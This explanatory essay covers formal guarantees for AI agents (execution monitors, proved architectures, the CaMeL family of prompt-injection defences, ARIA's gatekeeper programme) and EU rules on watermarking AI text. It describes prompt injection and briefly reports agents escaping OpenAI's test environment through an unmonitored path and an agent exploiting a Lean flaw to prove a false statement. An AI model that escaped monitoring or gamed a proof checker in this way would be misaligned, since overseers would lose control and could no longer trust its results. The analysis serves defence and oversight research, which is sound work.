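An execution monitor is a program that watches a running system and can block any action before it happens. A guard that inspects a program's text has to predict what the program will do, and no algorithm can do this for many rules. A monitor doesn't need to predict, because it can wait until the program is about to delete a file, for example, and stop it then. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can prevent every action on a list of harmful ones without stopping any program that takes none of them.

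Their theorem for monitors closely resembles the one for guards. A rule divides sequences of actions into permitted and forbidden ones, and once a sequence is forbidden, it stays forbidden whatever follows. A perfect monitor exists exactly when some algorithm can decide, for every finite sequence, whether it is forbidden.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices but requires approval for any payment above 100 euros. The monitor keeps a record of approvals and payments. When the agent tries to pay a supplier 250 euros, the monitor releases the money only if it finds an unused approval for that supplier and that amount. The check compares a few numbers and searches a finite list, so it always gives an answer. It works equally well whether the agent is mistaken, manipulated or malicious.

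The company may still have written the wrong rule. Twenty payments of 99 euros each add up to 1,980 euros, and none of them needs approval. A limit on the daily total per supplier would prevent this, and it is just as easy to enforce because the monitor only has to add, but someone has to think of it. (Someone also has to read what they approve. Amer and colleagues warn that a token human approval step is not responsible oversight.)

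"No unwise payment" can't be repaired in the same way. Whether a payment is unwise depends on whether the supplier will deliver, what else the company needs the money for, and what its owners want. None of this appears in the sequence of actions, and nobody has an exact rule for an algorithm to apply.

A monitor that can only stop a program also can't enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only rules that a program breaks at a definite moment. An agent never breaks the rule "pay every invoice eventually" at a definite moment, because it could still pay an unpaid invoice later, and stopping the agent would prevent it from doing so. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more rules.

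All this assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 used a path that the monitoring did not cover. A monitor also has the same difficulty as a guard when the harm is in a text rather than an action. Writing a file is an ordinary action, so the monitor would have to judge the file's contents before allowing it. If somebody later runs the file, a second monitor on that machine can stop the harmful action.

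McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, gives a proof of this kind for a whole agent architecture, in 12,000 lines that a proof checker has verified. Every use of memory, every call to a language model and every outside action must first pass a check. The proof assumes nothing about what the language model returns, so it holds even if the model behaves as badly as possible. It also shows that the checks never change the result of a run in which every action is permitted. If a check fails, the program hangs forever and the user gets no answer, which the theorem allows.

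McCann, who works for the company Mashin, states that the theorems cover an abstract architecture and not the compiled program that customers run. To connect the two, McCann tested more than 70,000 random sequences of instructions and found no disagreement between them. By the rule of three, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.004 percent of such sequences would produce a disagreement, but an adversary would not pick sequences at random.

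### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an order from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A list of forbidden actions is a poor defence, because whether an action such as sending an email is acceptable may depend on whether the user or the injected text prompted it.

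CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design that lets conventional software take into account who proposed an action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as two language models and an interpreter. The privileged model receives the user's request but none of the documents, and it writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools, and it can only return a value such as a name or a summary. The interpreter is conventional software that runs the plan and calls the tools.

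Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the messages, have the quarantined model extract an email address, and send the meeting time to that address. The software opens the messages only after the plan is complete, so nothing in them can add a step.

The messages can still influence which address the quarantined model returns. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. For example, a company might forbid its agent to send anything confidential to an address that came from an untrusted message.

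The main guarantee, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can decide which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it cannot create a new one. The threat model assumes that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy. The guarantee does not ensure that the plan is good, since the privileged model may get it wrong without outside interference, or that the quarantined model's summaries are true.

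### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on everyday tasks, with and without hostile text in what they read. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports results from running CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while a small number succeeded against SecureClaw. But CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30 percent), while SecureClaw completed 59 (61 percent). Under attack, CaMeL completed 31 percent of tasks and SecureClaw 57 percent.

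*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a smaller loss in completed tasks, reporting that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. A rival's adapted version of the code may understate CaMeL's performance, and results depend heavily on the settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Without those checks, the guarantee covers the plan but not the data that goes into it, so a buyer who compares completion rates needs to know whether the checks were on.

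Some of the drawbacks come from the design itself. An agent that has to plan before it reads will struggle with a request such as "do what's on the list Maria sent me", because the steps are in a document it has not yet read. Agents that operate a computer screen constantly have this problem, since where to click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to these agents. The privileged model writes the entire plan in advance, with loops and branches for screens it has not seen, and a quarantined model then identifies what is on the screen. A separate check compares different readings of the same screen and aborts the task if they suggest tampering. These plans are much longer, and they can fail when a pop-up appears that no branch covers.

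### Proofs for the newer designs

CaMeL's guarantee follows from how its parts are combined, but Garby and colleagues point out that it has no theorem proving that its interpreter tracks information correctly, and they found gaps where it does not. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, had already named formal proof as a crucial direction for later work.

As a replacement, Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved in Lean that if the labels don't allow a result to depend on a secret, changing the secret doesn't change the probabilities of that result, apart from any effect on whether the program finishes. The same holds for untrusted data and the results it should not influence. Useful agents sometimes need exceptions, so a program can declare an untrusted value trustworthy, but only with an explicit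 command that an auditor can search for. The interpreter in the proof is also the program that calls the language model, which removes much of the gap that McCann had to cover with tests.

On the banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda did about as well as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the interpreter respects the labels, but not that someone has written policies that rule out every result the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

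Peters-Gill and colleagues examined systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and found that giving each agent CaMeL's guarantee does not give it to the whole system. When one agent passes on text from a document, the next agent receives that text as an instruction from its user. They address this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that text keeps its label when it passes between agents. In tests with five language models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent of the time when each agent had it, and never with the new protocol. The drop from 0.2 percent to zero is small, but it matters against an adversary who knows that the gap exists. The protocol reduces the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models, so this reduction may shrink as models improve.

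CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Their example is an agent that helps a security team and may disconnect an important computer only after another team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the last step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite diagram of states and gives it to a model checker, a program that examines every path through the diagram. If a path leads to disconnection without approval, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model can add the missing step.

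CaMeLoT examines complete paths, so it can also enforce rules that no monitor could enforce just by stopping the agent, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Turing's result does not prevent this, because CaMeL's restricted Python leaves out the kinds of loop that make programs unpredictable. CaMeLoT assumes that the remaining loops may run any number of times, so it may reject a safe plan. This is tolerable when the agent can try another plan.

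### From actions to their effects

The rules so far concern tool calls. Enforcing them doesn't guarantee that a company making payments stays solvent or that opening a valve won't drown anyone. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending proof to such effects.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, if the world behaves as the world model describes.

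For example, an AI system might control the valve that fills a town's water tank. In the world model, an open valve raises the water by at most 3 centimetres a minute, a closed valve adds nothing, and people draw off an unknown amount. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 centimetres. Engineers install a simple gate between the AI system and the valve. The gate lets the valve open for the next minute only if the level is 97 centimetres or lower.

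The proof has the same form as the one about the chess bishop. The level starts at 100 or below. During a minute with the valve open, it starts at 97 or below and ends at 100 or below. During a minute with the valve closed, it cannot rise. So the tank never overflows, whatever the AI system tries to do.

The proof doesn't require knowing how the AI system works or how much water the town uses. It can also allow for a gauge that may be wrong by 2 centimetres if the gate uses 95 instead of 97. But if rain can run into the tank, the world model is wrong and the proof doesn't guarantee safety in a storm. A gate that never opens would also satisfy the specification, but it would leave the town without water.

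Guarantees of this kind can be probabilistic. Suppose the probability that the valve sticks open is at most one in a billion per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that it sticks during the year, and therefore the chance of an overflow, is at most about 0.05 percent.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot support such figures for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison is fair for water tanks and power grids, but people, unlike those systems, react to the engineer's calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving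 cars once used to them, and a safety record from before that change would no longer apply.

Their definition ranges from a formal proof that the system always meets its specification to an estimate of the risk that gets closer to a true bound as the computer runs longer. Only the formal proof is "guaranteed" in the everyday sense, and critics and supporters have sometimes talked past each other because they had different ends of this range in mind.

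### What ARIA set out to build, and what it changed

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to check and limit the actions of other AI agents. It hoped for guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would develop the tools for writing models and checking proofs, a second would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results in industry.

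Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, keeps the tools but changes much of the rest. The programme moved £18 million set aside for training AI systems into the tools, because commercial models had improved faster than ARIA expected. It also no longer counts on building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, the programme's director, now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an update on the programme, confirms that its work on applications has shifted in the same direction.

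The tools that Ammann describes are still mostly goals. The programme is designing a common language for systems that combine software, physics and chance, and a database that would accept a new claim only with a proof of it. It is also interested in certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The number 97 in the tank example is a very simple certificate, which anyone can check in a minute. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, an AI system could search for the equivalent, and a small, trusted program could check the result. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge what it has achieved.

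### Does the difficulty only move elsewhere?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, approves of formal verification as one method among several, but argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that its supporters promise far too much.

One objection is that nobody can reason formally about a model's weights. Even a small language model has billions of them, far more than verification tools can handle, and proofs that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely agree, and reply that they intend to verify the gate rather than the large model. This reply is completely convincing in the tank example, because the proof there holds for any AI system.

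Hatfield-Dodds' main objection is harder to answer. In this view, a world model and a specification only move the problem of safety, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. Other critics add that the best guarantees in use today cover only the software. Engineers can prove that the code in a spacecraft's landing system has no bugs of certain kinds, but not that the spacecraft will land. These critics also doubt that anyone can measure the state of a human body or a society well enough even to start a calculation about it.

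Supporters reply that a world model need not be exact, as long as it is cautious enough that whatever really happens lies within the range it allows. The tank's world model, for example, assumed only that people don't pour water back, and did not forecast how much they would use. Engineers can also compare the world model with what happens, as Ammann proposes, and look for anomalies while the system runs. If the water ever rises with the valve closed, the operators learn that the world model is wrong and can switch to a simpler, safer mode.

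This reply works when cautious limits are still tight enough to be useful. Engineers have such limits for tanks, from physics, and for many other machines. But the only safe limit anyone could defend on how a conversation affects a person is that almost anything might happen, and a gate built on that would have to block every conversation. Supporters accept this and don't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Ammann's examples are balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

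The two sides have also argued about machines that make DNA to order. Hatfield-Dodds mentions a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that such machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, and replies that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that the proof would cover much less. A board of biosafety experts would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This is feasible for the same reason as the payment rule, with a list in place of the limit of 100 euros. But Hatfield-Dodds' point about where the difficulty goes still holds, because the experts have to decide what is safe and the proof ensures only that the machine keeps to their decision.

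Critics also ask how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. Supporters suggest cryptographic seals and tamper-resistant hardware, which might also help outsiders check a developer's other claims.

Hatfield-Dodds' last objection concerns incentives. Some supporters would limit AI to producing verified software and solutions instead of letting it act freely. Hatfield-Dodds expects this approach to lose out commercially wherever machine learning does better than explicit programs. He also considers it unstable, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Verification can still help, since a gate can hold back an agent as well as a tool, but it can't make anyone install the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them everywhere,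 and ARIA's loss of confidence in an international agreement makes this objection stronger than it was in 2024.

### When proofs become cheap

When this debate began, both sides agreed that formal proofs took enormous amounts of expert work. They disagreed about whether AI would reduce that work in time, and it now has. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

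According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs, produced in collaboration with the company Theorem, cover the compiled code that computers actually run, which McCann's theorems left out. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million per library, which no team of human experts would have written.

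The objection that ordinary software takes too much work to verify is therefore much weaker than it was. This matters for AI safety even if nobody ever verifies a model, because monitors, gates and interpreters are software, as are the systems that a misused or misbehaving agent would try to break into. Developers now have much less excuse for using an unverified monitor on a powerful agent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows why this progress may not carry over to everything else. A program checks the proof's 17 million lines, so people only have to read the statement at the end, which takes a few lines and which mathematicians settled long ago. The statement is not about the physical world, so there is no world model to get wrong.

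Some software comes close to this. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library is equivalent to the original. The specification took almost no work because it was the old program. Other properties, such as a program never reading outside its own memory, are general enough to write once and use for thousands of programs.

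Most of what people want from a program is not written down so conveniently. Suppose someone asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Most programmers would notice that omission, but few would notice a similar one in the specification for a hospital's prescription system. An AI system that searches for the easiest proof is quite likely to find such an omission.

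Such mistakes matter more when proofs are easy to produce. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to understand and audit carefully. The program that checks the proofs also deserves more suspicion, because an OpenAI agent has already used a flaw in Lean to prove a false statement.

AI may eventually make specifications easier to write too. CaMeLoT has a language model turn a user's request into formal rules, and a conventional program then rejects any rule that is malformed or refers to tools that don't exist. A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. ARIA wants tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions and show them to a person. These tools would help people notice what they forgot, which is a large part of writing a specification, but they would help less when people disagree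 about what the rule should be.

AI has helped least with world models so far. An AI system can propose that demand on a power grid stays below some limit and derive a great deal from that assumption, but whether the assumption is true depends on the grid. In the tank example, an AI system could write the proof in seconds, but somebody would still have to check whether rain gets into the tank.

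## What must laws and institutions add before a watermark is of use?

A watermark protects nobody if its developer leaves it switched off, or if only the developer can check for it. OpenAI held back its text watermark for a long time. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had a reliable method for detecting essays written with ChatGPT. The method had been ready for about a year, and someone familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", but the company was still debating whether to use it.

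Anthropic gives the EU's AI Act as its reason for watermarking Claude's text, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) presents the company's new watermark as a response to the same law. The main methods had been public for two to four years by then, but the legal duty was new. Companies sometimes act without such a duty, as Google did when it put a watermark into Gemini before any EU duty applied.

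### The duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). According to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026), the duty extends to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

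A company cannot tell from Article 50 whether a watermark with a proved false positive rate of 1 percent is reliable enough, or whether the company must let outsiders use the detector. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, notes that the article's four requirements are hard to turn into measurable criteria.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by independent experts and published in June 2026, is more detailed and goes some way towards this. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged in July that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 50, and that a board of national representatives agreed the next day. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's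 *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies have a reason to do it. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* says that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with Article 50. They may also get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*.

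### What signatories agree to do

According to the Code, in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four requirements. Signatories must therefore mark most files, including PDFs and Word documents, with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there. The text that is easiest to copy and paste thus has only a watermark, which editing weakens.

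Signatories to the European Commission's Code need not watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Very short texts provably cannot carry a reliable watermark, but no theorem puts the limit at 200. The Code bases this limit on what current methods can do with "at least a basic level of reliability", and its drafters expect the threshold to fall. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that her group had discussed the threshold with major providers (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

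Under the Code, detectors must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very many requests. It may never charge regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups. The public must normally be able to use a system's detector if they may come across its output. Detectors for watermarks in plain text are an exception, because their results are less reliable and may mislead. Until better methods become established, companies may restrict these detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need. Someone who receives a suspicious letter therefore has no right to use a detector to check it, though a journalist does.

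Several provisions deal with practical matters that a proof takes for granted:

- A detector operated by the company must delete the text that someone submits as soon as the check is finished.
- On request, the user gets a digitally signed record of the result, with a time and a fingerprint of the text, which can later show exactly what the detector examined.
- A company that replaces its detector must make sure that the new one can still read old marks. If it closes down or gives up its detector without a replacement, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

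The last of these matters because a proof about a text from 2026 will still be valid in 2040, but nobody can use it without the key.

Signatories also promise not to strip metadata from files that users give them, where technically feasible, and not to market tools for removing marks. Their terms of use must forbid customers to remove metadata, though, as the Code states, nobody can guarantee that customers will obey. For open-source models, the documentation need only mention this as good practice.

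Companies must test their marks and detectors before release and regularly afterwards, and keep records. The national authorities that supervise products on the EU market can demand those records and access to the detectors. An authority can therefore test a detector directly instead of relying on the company's account of its internal tests, as customers must.

### Low error rates, but how low?

The Code requires "low error rates" on texts of different lengths and subjects, including both the company's own marked output and other content, but sets no numerical limit. It also has no common benchmark, so for now each company tests its watermark in its own way and the authorities review the results.

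The missing number matters a great deal for short texts. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

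At that setting, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human texts. A regulator might prefer a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which would reduce that to about 100, but the detector would then catch fewer marked passages. The drop is easy to estimate if the detector's scores follow a bell curve. A false positive rate of 1 percent puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Since 80 percent of marked 200-token passages exceed that, their average must be about 3.17. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 raises the threshold to 3.72, which only about 29 percent of those passages would reach. Both settings could be described as having "low error rates", even though the stricter one would miss most marked passages of that length.

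The robustness requirement has a different problem, which is that it is too strict. The Code lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back among the typical changes a mark should survive. Rijo reports that rewording or translation mostly removes OpenAI's mark, and that detection fell to 17 percent once a quarter of the words had changed. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a determined editor can always remove a watermark without making the text noticeably worse. Companies can comply only because the requirement applies "to the extent technically feasible". An authority that ignored those words would probably have to reject every text watermark in use. The proof directly helps the institution by showing which demand no company could meet.

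### One text and a hundred detectors

Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that offer the same open model, each of which watermarks the model's output with its own key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to check it with 100 detectors, because each can recognise only its own company's watermark.

Even if one website ran all 100 checks at once, false positives would add up. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given human text is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 percent. Every company's own guarantee would still be true, but nobody could rely on the combined result without resetting the detectors' thresholds. To keep the combined rate at 1 percent, each detector's rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. By the estimate above, a detector like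 OpenAI's would then find only about 29 percent of 200-token passages.

The European Commission's Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way to pass a query to the right detectors, run a shared detector, or add a "signpost", a publicly readable mark in the content that shows which detector to use. They may also use another solution that works equally well.

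A signpost would reduce the problem of multiple checks, since a reader would consult only the detector it points to. But in plain text, a hidden signpost also has to be encoded in the choice of words, so it competes with the watermark for the same limited entropy. The Code forbids solutions that weaken other watermarks, and complying may be difficult in a passage of 200 tokens. Shared detectors and common query systems don't change the text, but whoever runs them has to account for the number of keys when setting the alarm thresholds.

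### The first four months

Anthropic marks text from its new models everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It is also adding the watermark to models from before August. In November 2026, its list of supported models still showed partial support for four older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but the text detector was in private preview, open to the kinds of expert the Code names and to businesses that must check their own Claude output.

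OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks, along with text from its coding tool Codex. Text elsewhere won't be watermarked by default. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have to switch the watermark on themselves, which they can do in any country for some models. An essay that a student in Brazil writes with a new Claude model will therefore carry a watermark, while one written with ChatGPT probably won't. OpenAI also limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Its tools for checking images and audio are open to everyone.

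Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, so other developers can add the same kind of watermark, and OpenAI plans to release its own technology. Smaller companies therefore don't have to invent a method, though each will still have its own key.

Aaronson, who outlined a text watermark at OpenAI in 2022, told the news site EUobserver he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*). Ball objects that machines can read the marks, but people who come across the text learn nothing from them. The companies' caution about releasing detectors is also understandable, because a public detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag many people's writing. An adversary could also use it to test edits until the mark disappeared. The Code recommends countering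 such attacks by limiting the number of requests.

### Text outside the system

Some AI text will never carry a mark. A company that puts an open-weight model into a chatbot for the EU market has to mark the output, whether or not it has signed the Code. But the Code only encourages the model's developer to build in a watermark, and someone who wants to write thousands of fake reviews can run the model on a private computer and leave the watermark out to avoid detection.

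In other cases, the law and the watermark cover different text. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, in the draft that Garina describes, generally exclude spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion from the duty. A watermark's strength depends instead on how many of the words the model chose. Light corrections leave too weak a mark to detect, which happens to fit the guidelines, but a thorough rewrite to improve someone's English may leave a strong one.

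This will affect many people. CEPA, a think tank, cites a British Council estimate that for every native speaker of English, about four people have learned it as an additional language, and many of them use AI to polish their writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says that press offices' own drafts could carry an AI signature after Claude has tidied or translated them. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, considers it reasonable for a company that marks text on this scale not to distinguish between text that Claude wrote and text that it contributed to.

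Article 50(4) requires publishers to disclose AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an article written entirely by AI without telling its readers, while a press release that a human drafted contains a hidden mark. Both results are defensible, since the editor answers for the article, but they will mislead readers who expect a mark to separate human from machine writing.

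Readers may also take the absence of a mark as a sign that a person wrote the text. Suppose that half of the 200-token passages a fact-checker receives come straight from ChatGPT with OpenAI's watermark, and people wrote the rest. If the detector has 80 percent power and a false positive rate of 1 percent, a passage it doesn't flag still has a 17 percent chance of being ChatGPT's. If editing has cut the power to 17 percent, that chance is 46 percent, barely below the 50 percent before the check. Text from unmarked models would make the absence of a mark even weaker evidence that a person wrote the passage. The Code requires signatories to present detection results in a way that people can understand, but only encourages them to teach the public how to interpret those results.

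### China and California

China relies more on visible labels. Its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require services such as chatbots to put a visible notice on generated text and to record its origin in the metadata of files. Platforms must check for that metadata and tell users when they find it. The measures encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them. People can read a visible notice without a key, detector or statistical test, but anyone can delete it before passing the text on.

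California's AI Transparency Act covers providers with more than a million monthly users. As amended in 2025, it takes effect on 2 August 2026 and requires hidden marks and a free public detection tool for images, video and audio. It does not cover text, the medium for which the EU had to make an exception to public access.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Many Claude users were angry about the watermark, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports that some users feared others would see a mark and assume the AI had done all the work. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame. The fear has some basis, because Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated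 it.

Another complaint is that watermarks make writing worse. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* describes the argument that a model will sometimes pick a less precise word because the watermark makes that word more likely. Bontcheva replies that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold exempts. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agrees, and a Commission spokesperson also denies that the rules make AI writing worse.

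The critics have a point about the green list, which changes the model's probabilities, but not about Aaronson's scheme or the usual form of SynthID-Text, which preserve them on average over keys. The Code requires the mark to be imperceptible but does not require the scheme to preserve the probabilities, so customers who care about exact wording should ask which scheme their provider uses.

A single document can also carry several marks. A PDF might have signed metadata, a watermark, a signpost and a visible icon, and a text that went through both Claude and ChatGPT might carry traces of two watermarks. The European Commission's Code addresses some of this by requiring detectors to show, where feasible, which kind of mark a result rests on. It also recommends a single metadata entry for several edits by the same system and advises companies not to overwhelm the public with detail. These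 provisions don't settle what a reader should conclude when two companies' detectors both flag the same page.

Every provider, large or small, bears the cost of these requirements. Lisinska and Castro (2024) warned in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* that watermarking might be neither feasible nor effective for some media. In response to worries about cost, the Commission says that the Code suits organisations of different sizes and that about half of the signatories are small or recently established. These smaller signatories can use other companies' marks and detectors, and they have lighter documentation duties. But their number is weak evidence that the burden is light, because a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and may face more questions.

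For text, the benefit is still modest. The system works best on unedited passages of more than a few hundred words from companies that obey the law, and it mainly helps experts who have access to a detector. A fact-checker, for example, could use it to check whether hundreds of similar posts came from the same company's model. It does little for ordinary readers, and the Code sets no date by which companies must open their text detectors to the public.

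## Who decides how much error is acceptable, and who answers for it?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "low error rates" but does not specify a number. Every guarantee contains a number that somebody has to choose, such as the epsilon of a privacy claim, the false positive rate of a detector or the failure rate a developer will tolerate. Mathematics shows what follows from the choice, but whether a false positive rate of 1 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose writing the detector wrongly flags. A website might label the text, or a university might expel the student.

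### From a flag to a verdict

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays and AI wrote 2 percent of them, or 200. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI-written essays and has a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 160 of the 200, along with 98 of the 9,800 that students wrote themselves. Of the 258 flagged essays, 160, or 62 percent, are AI-written. A university that punished every flagged student would punish 98 innocent ones, even though the detector met its stated error rates.

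Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in August 2023, when it switched off Turnitin's AI detector, which judges text by its style. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before. At the 1 percent false positive rate that Turnitin claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

A stricter setting that reduces the false positive rate to 1 in 10,000 would also cut the power from 80 to about 29 percent, by the earlier bell-curve estimate for short passages. The detector would then flag 58 of the AI essays and, on average, one human essay. That would spare 97 students a false accusation and let another 102 AI essays through, so the stricter setting is better if a false accusation is even 10 percent worse than a missed AI essay. It is also better by the standard of the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty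 people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

But if AI wrote half of the essays, the strict setting would spare about 50 students and let another 2,550 AI essays through, or about 51 for each student spared. By Blackstone's ratio, the looser setting would then be better. A university therefore has to estimate how common cheating is and decide how much worse it is to punish an innocent student than to miss a guilty one, and the detector's developer can't do either for it.

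Students also hand in more than one essay. If errors are independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once at the 1 percent rate, and a 0.4 percent chance at the stricter rate.

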